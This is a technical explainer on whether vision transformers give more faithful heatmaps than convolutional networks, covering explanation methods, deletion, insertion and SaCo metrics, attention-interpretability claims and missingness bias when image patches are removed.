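# Whether vision transformers produce more faithful heatmaps than convolutional networks

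## Heatmaps, faithfulness and the two kinds of network

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of categories. It receives the picture as a grid of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. A final step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the output for a photograph might be 0.91 for "sailboat", 0.04 for "pier" and 0.05 spread over the other categories. Much of the research uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

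A network uses millions of learned numbers to turn pixels into scores, and nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly off them. Researchers therefore compute heatmaps. A heatmap, also called an attribution map or saliency map, is the size of the image and gives each region a number for how much it mattered to the output. Laid over the photograph in colour, it appears to show why the network predicted "sailboat", but it may be wrong. A heatmap is faithful if the regions it marks really drove the prediction.

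Convolutional networks dominated computer vision through the 2010s, and vision transformers, introduced in 2020, have since taken over much of the field. The two kinds of classifier compute scores from pixels in quite different ways, and this determines which heatmaps researchers can compute for each.

### How a convolutional network reaches a score

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image. Each filter responds strongly wherever its pattern occurs, and its responses form a grid called a feature map. Further layers apply filters to these maps, combining edges into textures and textures into parts such as ears or wheels. The grids become coarser in later layers, and the last ones in GoogLeNet, a well-known network from 2014, have only 7 by 7 cells.

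Each cell in a convolutional network's feature map depends directly only on its neighbourhood in the layer below, and if a pattern moves in the image, the response moves with it. So even near the end of the network, the top left cell of a feature map still responds mainly to the top left of the image.

To get from these grids to a single score for "sailboat", many networks average each feature map over all its positions and then take a weighted sum of the averages. ResNet-50, the convolutional network in many of the comparisons with transformers, works this way. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, saw that this ending yields a heatmap almost for free. Write $a_k(p)$ for the value of the $k$-th feature map at position $p$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight of that map in the score of class $c$. It makes no difference whether one sums over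 positions or over maps first, so apart from a constant the score is

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{p}m_c(p),\qquad\text{with}\quad m_c(p)=\sum_k w_k^c\,a_k(p).$$

Each position has one number $m_c(p)$, and Zhou and colleagues call the grid of these numbers a class activation map. The numbers add up exactly to the score, so each is the contribution of its position. Stretching the small grid to the size of the photograph is less exact, because every cell draws on a wide patch of the picture that overlaps with its neighbours' patches. The method also requires the network to end in this particular way. Older networks such as AlexNet end with layers that mix all positions together, so the researchers had to remove those layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

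### How a vision transformer reaches a score

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to pieces of images instead of words. Their Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned projection turns each patch into a token, a vector of 768 numbers in the "Base" version, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also puts a class token in front of the patch tokens, which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. ViT-B/16 is the Base version with 16-pixel patches.

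Each of the 12 layers of ViT-B/16 starts with attention. Every token yields three vectors through learned projections: a query, a key and a value. If the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect these vectors and $d$ is their length, the layer computes

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad O=AV.$$

Row $i$ of $A$ holds weights that add up to one, and the output for token $i$ is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. To "attend" to a token means only to give it weight in this average. Each layer runs twelve of these computations, called heads, in parallel. A small network then transforms each token separately. Skip connections add the input of each step to its output, so a token also keeps much of the information it already held.

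ViT-B/16 uses global attention, so any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token, not the other 196 tokens, so information must reach the class token to affect the answer. The model has no equivalent of the exact sum over positions that gave Zhou and colleagues their heatmap. By the last layer, each patch token also contains information from across the image.

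The designs also differ in how much data they need. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers trained only on ImageNet were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but that the order reversed with 14 to 300 million training images. If someone downloads one network of each kind to compare their heatmaps, the two will therefore probably differ in training as well as design.

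Hierarchical transformers share features with both kinds of network. In Swin, the best known, tokens attend only within local windows, which shift from layer to layer so that information can cross their borders. Swin divides a 224-pixel image into a grid of 56 cells a side, then merges neighbouring tokens three times, reducing the grid to 28, 14 and finally 7 cells a side. It has no class token. As Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) point out in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, its classifier uses the spatial average of the last grid, which is in the same position as a convolutional network's last feature maps. Most newer designs also omit the class token. Of the seven transformers that Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) examined in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, only ViT-B/16 has one.

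### The explanation methods

An explanation method is a procedure that computes a heatmap from a network and an image. Studies in this literature mostly use six such methods, several of which use gradients. A gradient measures how much the class score would change if a pixel or a value deep inside the network changed slightly.

Grad-CAM extends the class activation map to networks with other endings. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights $w_k^c$, which exist only in some networks, by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$:

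$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big).$$

The maximum discards evidence against the class. Swin's last grid can serve directly as $A^k$. ViT-B/16's final patch tokens cannot, because its classifier uses only the class token, so the gradient at every patch token of the final output is zero. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, avoided this problem by applying Grad-CAM to the class token's row in the last attention layer. Nishankar and colleagues apply it to the patch tokens that enter the last layer, and both groups call the result Grad-CAM.

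Integrated gradients work on the pixels themselves. A plain gradient can be zero where a feature has already done all it can for the score, so Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up gradients along a straight line from a reference image $x'$, usually black, to the real image $x$. Pixel $i$ gets

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

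where $F$ is the network's output for the class. The values for all pixels sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, so the heatmap accounts for the whole difference between the picture and blackness. A pixel that is already black gets zero whatever its role, a side effect of the factor in front. The method needs only gradients and runs on any of these networks.

Attention rollout exists for transformers alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat attention weights as shares of information that pass from token to token and multiply them through the layers. With $W_\ell$ for the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ for the skip connection,

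$$R_\ell=\left(\tfrac12W_\ell+\tfrac12I\right)R_{\ell-1},\qquad R_0=I .$$

The heatmap is the class token's row of the final $R$, reshaped into the 14 by 14 grid of patches. The formula doesn't include the class, so a picture with a cat and a dog gets the same map for both. It also leaves out the value vectors and the small networks between attention steps, and a token can draw heavy attention without mattering to the class, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes. The original evidence for rollout came from text. In a six-layer language model, rollout at the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out words, against 0.29 for raw attention. In a larger model that classified the tone of sentences, the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema themselves urged caution because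 rollout makes many simplifying assumptions, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats the result as a description of how attention spreads, separate from what happens to the tokens' contents.

Relevance propagation for transformers, the method of Chefer and colleagues, repairs some of this. It starts with one unit of relevance at the chosen class and hands it back layer by layer, in proportion to what each part contributed, with a normalization that keeps the total constant. In every layer it multiplies the relevance $R$ of each attention weight by that weight's gradient $\nabla A$, keeps the positive products, averages over heads and adds the identity:

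$$\bar A=I+\mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big[(\nabla A\odot R)^{+}\big].$$

The remaining steps are the same as in rollout, with $\bar A$ in place of plain attention. The gradients make the map specific to a class. As published, the method is still limited to ViT and its close relatives because it needs attention matrices and a class token. AttnLRP, a later method in the same line of work, has the same restriction in practice. Nishankar and colleagues could run it properly only on ViT-B/16, since the available software has no rules for the attention in the newer designs.

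RISE ignores the inside of the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover the image with thousands of random masks, record the class probability each time, and average the masks with those probabilities as weights:

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb E[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda).$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M_i$ the $i$-th mask, $f$ the class probability and $\lambda$ a pixel. A pixel scores high if the class probability tends to stay high when that pixel is visible. The masks start as small, coarse grids and are smoothed as they are enlarged, which avoids hard edges in the masked image but also blurs the heatmaps.

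*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, another black-box method. LIME splits the image into superpixels (patches of similar colour), greys out random subsets of them and records the network's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the output based on which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to versions close to the original image. The model's coefficients form the heatmap. RISE and LIME need hundreds or thousands of network runs per image, but they work with any network.

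| Explanation method | Convolutional network | Global-attention transformer (ViT-B/16) | Hierarchical transformer (Swin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | yes | yes, after adaptation | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes |
| Attention rollout | no | yes | no |
| Relevance propagation (Chefer and colleagues) | no | yes | not as published |
| RISE | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME | yes | yes | yes |

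### Faithfulness, plausibility and localization

Selvaraju and colleagues define the faithfulness of a visualization as its "ability to accurately explain the function learned by the model". Others call this fidelity or, as in Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth's *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), correctness. A heatmap cannot be perfectly faithful, because only the full network completely describes its own behavior. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore require only that a heatmap match how the network behaves on images close to the one being explained.

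Plausibility is how well a heatmap matches what a person thinks should matter, such as the boat in a picture of a boat or the lesion in a scan. Localization scores measure something close to this. One such score, the pointing game, is the share of pictures in which the hottest pixel lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. A stricter version measures how much of the heatmap's total value lies within the object's exact outline.

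A heatmap can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised boats by the presence of water. A faithful heatmap for that classifier highlights the water instead of the boat, so it looks wrong to a person and gets a low localization score. A heatmap that highlighted the hull would be plausible and well localized, but it would misrepresent how the classifier recognised boats.

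The same classifier also relied on an irrelevant cue to recognise horses, as *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) showed by experiment. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its training collection had a photographer's source tag in a corner, and the heatmaps highlighted the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the score for "horse" dropped sharply. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". This classifier was an older kind that did not use a neural network. When a neural network was given the same pictures, its heatmaps centred on the horse and rider, and removing the tag left its prediction almost unchanged. The correct heatmap for the same photograph therefore differed between the two classifiers, and a box drawn around the horse could not have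 shown which heatmap was correct for which classifier.

Petsiuk and colleagues object to localization scores in general. If a network calls something a car partly because of the road, a heatmap that correctly highlights the road scores worse because the road lies outside the box around the car. This matters more when comparing two different kinds of network. A better localization score for one may mean that its heatmaps are more faithful, or that it relies more on the object and less on the surroundings. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

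### Deletion and insertion scores

The usual way to test faithfulness is to intervene, as with the source tag, and to do it automatically. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two scores that became standard. For the deletion score, one removes pixels from the image in the order of the heatmap, highest first, and follows the probability of the predicted class as it falls. For the insertion score one starts from a blank or blurred image and puts the pixels in, again highest first. Each score is the area under the resulting curve. In the notation of Jia and colleagues, slightly simplified,

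$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1P\big(c\mid x_{\setminus f}\big)\,df,\qquad \text{Insertion}=\int_0^1P\big(c\mid x_{+f}\big)\,df,$$

where $c$ is the predicted class, $x_{\setminus f}$ is the image without its highest-scored fraction $f$, and $x_{+f}$ is the blank image with only that fraction filled in. Low deletion and high insertion count as faithful.

Suppose a network gives "sailboat" a probability of 0.9. If the probability falls in a straight line to zero as the first 10% of the pixels are removed, the deletion score is half of 0.9 times 0.1, or 0.045. If it falls in a straight line but reaches zero only when every pixel is gone, the score is 0.45. In practice, researchers remove pixels in steps, and Jia and colleagues used 20 steps.

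Removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and the choice of fill value can affect the result. Petsiuk and colleagues note, for example, that a classifier may mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain grey canvas for a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, where edges are softer. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often still recognise an object when small regions of it are only blurred. Other researchers use black for both.

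Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a picture with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's predicted probability may drop for that reason alone. They wrote that they could not think of an empirical test that separated three sources of a bad result: artifacts of the damaged picture, faults in the network and faults in the explanation method. This is a problem when comparing explanation methods on a single network, and a worse one when comparing networks, because convolutional networks and transformers react differently to removal regardless of the heatmap.

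The two scores don't always favour the same heatmap, either. *Making Sense of Dependence*, a 2022 paper on a black-box explanation method, compares them on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with one small convolutional network. It reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It prefers deletion because that test starts from the real picture, which resembles what the network was trained on. This matters for comparisons between designs because a heatmap's resolution often depends on the network. Rollout on ViT-B/16 gives a 14 by 14 grid, while Grad-CAM on a typical convolutional network gives a 7 by 7 grid. Some of the difference in their scores could come from resolution alone.

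### Three questions in one

"Are heatmaps more faithful for vision transformers?" is at least three questions, and papers on the subject often slide from one to another.

One can ask whether a given explanation method is more faithful on transformers, for example by running integrated gradients on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 and comparing the scores of the two sets of heatmaps. This holds the method fixed, but it excludes rollout and relevance propagation, which people designed for transformers. The comparison is also less controlled for Grad-CAM, because its heatmaps on ViT-B/16 depend on the adapter used.

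Another question is whether the best method for a transformer beats the best method for a convolutional network, which is what somebody choosing a classifier for a hospital or a factory would want to know. Such a study scores pairs of networks and methods. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this about their own main comparison, which gives each network its "most natural" method (rollout for ViT, Grad-CAM for the others), though that may not be its best. Chefer and colleagues tested several methods on the same ViT-Base by masking pixels in the order of the heatmap and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their own method got 17.0, rollout 20.1 and their version of Grad-CAM 34.1. With a spread that wide within one network, whether a transformer beats a convolutional network can depend on which explanation method is chosen for it. The answer can also change when somebody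 invents a better method.

The third possibility is that the network itself is easier to explain with any heatmap. A heatmap has one number for each region, so a perfect heatmap would exist if the network's score were a plain sum of contributions from separate regions. If the score depends on combinations of regions, there may be no perfect heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs rise from zero to 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit for the result to the input that stopped at 1. Another method, which averages over the orders in which one could switch the inputs on, gives each input half. They call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", a behaviour that no selection of superpixels can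 express.

Some networks do seem easier to explain than others. Hesse and colleagues included two convolutional networks designed to be explainable, one of which scores small pieces of the image separately and averages the results, and found their heatmaps more correct than those of standard networks. Explainability can therefore vary a good deal even among convolutional networks. To show that transformers in general are easier or harder to explain, a study would need to test several explanation methods on each network and use a score that means the same thing for both kinds. Hesse and colleagues say the deletion score doesn't meet this requirement because it depends directly on the network's output, so it can change when the network's probabilities become more or less confident, even if the heatmap stays the same.

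## The claim that attention makes transformers inherently interpretable

Some researchers expect transformers to produce more faithful heatmaps even before measuring them. They argue that most explanation methods work from outside the network. LIME approximates the network with a simpler model, and integrated gradients computes gradients on a series of darkened copies of the image. Either step can introduce errors. Attention weights need no such step, because the network itself computes them while making its prediction. They are positive and add up to one, so it is natural to read them as shares. With global attention, they also link every patch to the class token in every layer.

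The claim has some basis. In ViT-B/16, attention is the only operation that carries information from the patches to the class token, so if a boat's hull affects the prediction, that effect passes through the attention weights.

### Who makes the claim

In *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a proposal that vision transformers are "inherently more interpretable". They write that attention gives "a direct way to understand" how regions of the image influence the model's prediction, while convolutional networks need post hoc methods, applied to a finished network. They later advise weighing the better performance of convolutional networks against the potential transparency of transformers, particularly in clinical use, so the claim could affect which network a hospital chooses.

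Neither of the two papers cited for this claim makes it. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) study why attention helps networks train and generalise, and they don't discuss explanations. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compare the internal representations of the two kinds of network. Their closing lines mention interpretability as something their findings and future work may help with. Some of their measurements count against the claim.

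Other papers make much the same claim without those citations. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls attention maps "a form of built-in interpretability" and adds that they support the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) classify attention maps as intrinsic explanations that offer "direct insight into the model's internal workings".

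In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) reserve "interpretability" for models that are transparent by design, such as linear models and decision trees, where a clinician can trace how inputs become outputs. A transformer with 12 layers is not much like a decision tree. The closest thing to transparency by design in this literature is the exact sum behind class activation maps, which belongs to convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. Martin and colleagues write that attention rollout works "without requiring a separate post hoc mechanism", yet they count it among the eleven post hoc methods in their study.

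### What a weight leaves out

An attention map shows the weight $a_i$ that each token's value vector $v_i$ gets in the average $o=\sum_i a_i v_i$. It leaves out the vectors themselves, so it doesn't show what each token contributes to the class score.

An example is a tiny network with one head and one layer, which adds up its class scores directly from $o$. The picture has three patches, and each patch's value vector holds one number for "sailboat" and one for "pier".

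| Patch | Attention weight | Value for "sailboat" | Contribution to "sailboat" | Value for "pier" | Contribution to "pier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hull | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Pier | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Score | | | 0.6 | | 0.4 |

The attention map is hottest on the sky, which contributes nothing to either score. Because attention weights cannot be negative, the map also marks the pier as mildly important for "sailboat", even though the pier lowers the score for that class.

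Even in this toy case, whether the sky affects the score depends on how one intervenes. Replacing the sky's value vector with zeros changes nothing, since it already holds zeros. Deleting the sky patch raises the score for "sailboat" from 0.6 to 2.0, because the remaining weights must again add up to one, so the hull gets two thirds and the pier one third. The sky had been lowering the score by taking weight from the other patches. Neither result fits a map that presents the sky as the main reason for the prediction.

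The table also has only one column of weights because plain attention, like rollout, gives the same map for every class. A single map can't show that the hull drives the score for "sailboat" while the pier drives the score for "pier".

Experiments on text support the same conclusion. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes a study by Jain and Wallace on several language tasks, in which attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance. Jain and Wallace then constructed weights as different as possible from the originals, which shifted attention to other words but left the prediction almost unchanged. If two very different sets of weights give nearly the same prediction, it's hard to present either as the reason for it.

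Language researchers continued to disagree. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, note that a reply to Jain and Wallace proposed other tests and defended attention as interpretable in limited circumstances. But if attention is interpretable only in limited circumstances, interpretability is not inherent in the architecture.

### From 144 matrices to one heatmap

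For each image, ViT-B/16 produces 144 attention matrices, one for each head in each layer. Making a heatmap from them means reducing about 5.6 million weights to 196 numbers.

Each head applies its attention weights to its own value vectors, and a learned projection then mixes the results, so the network never merges the attention matrices into one map. Producing a heatmap requires an added rule, such as taking only the last layer, averaging the heads or multiplying the layers together. These rules are approximations from outside the network, which attention was supposed to make unnecessary.

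Different rules for combining attention weights give different maps. Besides rollout, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow, which treats the network as a system of pipes whose capacities are the attention weights, and computes how much could flow from each input to the output. According to Mondal and Jagtap, rollout generally gives sharper maps and attention flow broader ones. Both methods start from the same weights, so we can't tell from the weights alone which map is right.

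### The path around attention

Skip connections carry each token past the attention step unchanged. Raghu and colleagues measured this effect in ViT-B/16 by dividing the length of the vector on the skip connection by the length of the vector that the attention step or the small network adds to it. A high ratio means the token passes through mostly unchanged. The ratios were much higher than in a ResNet-50. In the first half of the network, the class token travelled mainly along the skip connections, while attention and the small network altered the patch tokens considerably. In the second half, the pattern reversed.

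Rollout includes skip connections through the identity matrix, so Mondal and Jagtap are not quite right to criticize it for ignoring them. But it gives these connections a share of one half in every layer and for every token, and a constant share cannot fit a ratio that differs between tokens and reverses midway.

In ViT-B/32, the same design with larger patches, Raghu and colleagues found that the class token changes rapidly in the later layers, mostly through the small networks that follow attention. Those networks process each token separately, so they can't bring in information from other regions of the image. But they can amplify, cancel or reverse the evidence that attention has brought in, and attention maps don't show this.

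A defender of transformers could base the claim on the patch tokens instead of the attention weights. One can apply the final classifier to each patch token as if it were the class token, then map the scores for a class such as "elephant" over the image. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, did this for dozens of trained transformers and counted how often the patches on the object scored higher, on average, than the background.

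For a standard ViT-B/16, the map was aligned in 98.4% of images. For a ViT-B/16 trained with a different optimisation procedure, sharpness-aware minimization, it was aligned in 6.4% and usually inverted. For DeiT models, which follow the ViT design with another training recipe, the share of aligned maps ranged from 92.2% for the Base size to 1.4% for the Small size. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the inversions, since all the models classified well. Schaffer and colleagues also proved that, for a simple task, a one-layer transformer can implement the best possible rule in infinitely many ways, some giving aligned maps and others inverted ones.

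Their percentages measure plausibility, because they compare the maps with object outlines, and the study concerns patch tokens, not attention weights. Still, it is hard to call a property inherent in an architecture if a change in training procedure reverses it.

### Attention maps against convolutional heatmaps

Saliency-Bench applies the same tests to attention maps and convolutional heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues assembled eight datasets with human-marked regions or object outlines, on tasks from spotting pancreatic tumours to finding prohibited items in X-rayed luggage. They ran six explanation methods on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19: Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, input times gradient, RISE and occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time. They used only attention maps for ViT-B/16.

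They reported three scores. To compute overlap, they thresholded the heatmap into a binary mask, then divided the area it shares with the human mask by the total area the two masks cover. The pointing game uses the same human mask, and both scores measure plausibility. The third, the insertion score, starts from a blank image and is meant to measure faithfulness, but it also depends on the network.

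In the table below, "best conv." is the highest score among the twelve convolutional network-method pairs.

| Task | Overlap: attention | Overlap: best conv. | Pointing: attention | Pointing: best conv. | Insertion: attention | Insertion: best conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 0.370 | 0.344 | 0.380 | 0.331 | 0.671 | 0.845 |
| Nature or city | 0.526 | 0.543 | 0.386 | 0.478 | 0.763 | 0.923 |
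| Lung nodules | 0.157 | 0.150 | 0.305 | 0.290 | 0.687 | 0.640 |
| Pancreatic tumours | 0.133 | 0.128 | 0.285 | 0.272 | 0.661 | 0.590 |
| Luggage | 0.204 | 0.167 | 0.766 | 0.698 | 0.683 | 0.642 |
| Pets | 0.306 | 0.186 | 0.273 | 0.374 | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| Actions | 0.335 | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.430 | 0.680 | 0.719 |
| Objects | 0.512 | 0.543 | 0.316 | 0.411 | 0.720 | 0.726 |

Attention beats all twelve convolutional pairs on five of the eight datasets for overlap, and on four each for pointing and insertion. This is a respectable result, since choosing the best of twelve pairs after the fact favours the convolutional side. Attention has a higher insertion score than Grad-CAM with ResNet-18 on seven of the eight datasets.

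The plausibility scores don't always rank the methods the same way. On pets, attention has by far the best overlap, but ten of the twelve convolutional pairs place their hottest pixel on the animal more often. On actions, attention has lower overlap than all twelve pairs.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the good scores to self-attention, which captures relations across the whole image. Their experiment can't show this because they changed the network and the explanation method together, so the advantage could come from either. RISE runs on any classifier, but they did not run it on ViT-B/16. The explanation method can change the score a great deal even within one network. On the nature-or-city task, ResNet-18 gets an insertion score of 0.923 with RISE, 0.691 with Grad-CAM and 0.511 with integrated gradients.

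The insertion scores also depend on factors other than the heatmap. Five of the tasks have only two classes, so a network may return a probability near 0.5 before any useful pixel appears, which already accounts for a good part of the score. How quickly the probability then rises depends on how well the network handles images with most of their pixels missing. A random-heatmap control for each network would have shown how much of the score is unrelated to the heatmap, but the published tables include none.

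### A ranking within transformers

Wu and colleagues designed their metric, SaCo, partly because existing tests could not reliably distinguish an explanation from noise. In one example, a photograph of a linnet, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the predicted probability by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by either of two real explanation methods or by random values.

SaCo doesn't remove pixels cumulatively. It sorts them by heatmap score and splits them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten. It then replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the rest of the picture intact, and records the drop in probability $\Delta_i$. With $s_i$ for the total heatmap score of group $i$, the metric compares every pair of groups:

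$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}|s_i-s_j|},\qquad \sigma_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if }\Delta_i\ge\Delta_j\\-1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose three groups have heatmap scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The first group has both the highest score and the largest effect, so we add the differences between its score and the other two, 3 and 5. The second group has a higher score than the third but a smaller effect, so we subtract their difference, 2. The total is 6 out of a possible 10, or 0.6. A perfect ordering gets 1 and random values get about 0.

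Wu and colleagues applied ten methods to three global-attention transformers: ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. These are the average results on ImageNet.

| Explanation method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM (attention with gradients, all layers) | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Relevance propagation (Chefer and colleagues) | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT (attention-based, class-specific) | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
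| Partial LRP (older relevance propagation) | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Raw attention does better than noise but not well, and its rank depends on the settings. With 20 groups, it falls below integrated gradients. ATTCAT moves from sixth place with five groups to second with 20. Rankings also depend on the metric. Integrated gradients are near the bottom here, but Wu and colleagues found that they did best on three older metrics that remove the highest-scored pixels first.

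This ranking is not evidence that transformers produce more faithful heatmaps than convolutional networks, because Wu and colleagues tested no convolutional network to compare with the 0.456. Grad-CAM's 0.114 comes from an adapted version run on transformers, which Grad-CAM was not designed for, and it could score much higher on a ResNet-50. The ranking is also compatible with the opposite conclusion. If general methods work badly on transformers, transformers may be harder to explain, and methods designed for them may only partly compensate.

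Running SaCo on convolutional networks would help, though it wouldn't fully solve the problem. SaCo uses only the order of the probability drops, not their size, so it depends less on a network's confidence than the deletion score does. Random values also score about zero on any network. But if removing a tenth of the image barely changes a network's output, tiny and perhaps accidental differences determine the order. A good heatmap would then score low because the network is robust to missing pixels.

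### Attention as an ingredient

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues started with the last layer's attention weights and added the weights from all the other layers, the gradients of the class score with respect to the weights, or both. With ten groups, the last layer alone scored 0.184. Adding the other layers raised this to 0.245, adding gradients raised it to 0.378, and adding both raised it to 0.456.

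Unlike the attention weights, the gradients indicate whether more attention to a token would raise or lower the score of a particular class. But using them makes the method post hoc, like Grad-CAM, with its own assumptions and possible errors.

Another approach is to change the network, as Mondal and Jagtap do with IA-ViT, which adds a second, simpler part to a vision transformer. This part uses a single attention head to make its own prediction from the patch tokens, and is trained to match the main classifier. Its heatmaps had better deletion and insertion scores than post hoc methods on two datasets, one of small photographs and one of faces. But because the heatmaps come from the added part, how faithfully they explain the main classifier depends on how closely that part imitates it.

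People who design explanation methods for transformers can use attention, a signal that ordinary convolutional networks don't have. For convolutional networks, they can use feature maps. Researchers have to measure which signal leads to more faithful heatmaps, usually by removing parts of the image.

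## What happens when image patches are removed

Most tests of faithfulness remove part of an image and record how the prediction changes. LIME and RISE also remove parts of the image to compute their heatmaps. Both uses assume that a removed region stops contributing to the prediction. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested this assumption on a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, and it failed badly for the ResNet-50. They call errors "missingness bias" when they come from how the removed region looks rather than from the loss of its content.

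### Fill values and dropped tokens

A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum over a small window of pixels, and every cell in the window must hold a number. A square can therefore be removed from the image only by replacing it with something else. A black square adds four sharp edges to the image, which activate the filters that respond to edges, and later layers build on those responses.

A ViT needs a complete image only for its first step, when it turns each patch into a token and adds the vector for the patch's position. After that, attention works on a set of tokens, and the set can have any size. One can therefore discard the tokens of the unwanted patches and pass on the rest, which keep their original position vectors. If $S$ is the set of remaining tokens, including the class token, then the weight of token $j$ in the average for token $i$ is

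$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\in S}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},\qquad j\in S,$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors. A dropped patch appears neither above nor below the line, so there is no fill value to choose.

Dropping a token removes a whole patch. When the region to be removed covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues still drop the entire token, so the transformer loses slightly more of the picture than the convolutional network does. The technique also doesn't work directly with Swin, which needs a complete grid because it merges neighbouring tokens.

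### ResNet-50 and ViT-S with patches missing

Jain and colleagues trained both networks on ImageNet themselves. ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters, and ViT-S, a smaller relative of ViT-B/16, has 22 million. Both were trained on pictures altered only by random crops and mirror flips. This matters because heavier alterations can teach a network to cope with damaged pictures.

They then removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 test images, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping the tokens for ViT-S. They removed the patches either at random, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. They used a ResNet-50 saliency map to rank the patches for both networks.

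One example image shows a flatworm. With patches removed, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. ViT-S predicted "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once. The ResNet-50 errors are understandable, since scattered black squares look like a crossword.

When half of each image in the set was removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions clustered in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly over the 1,000 classes, as they should.

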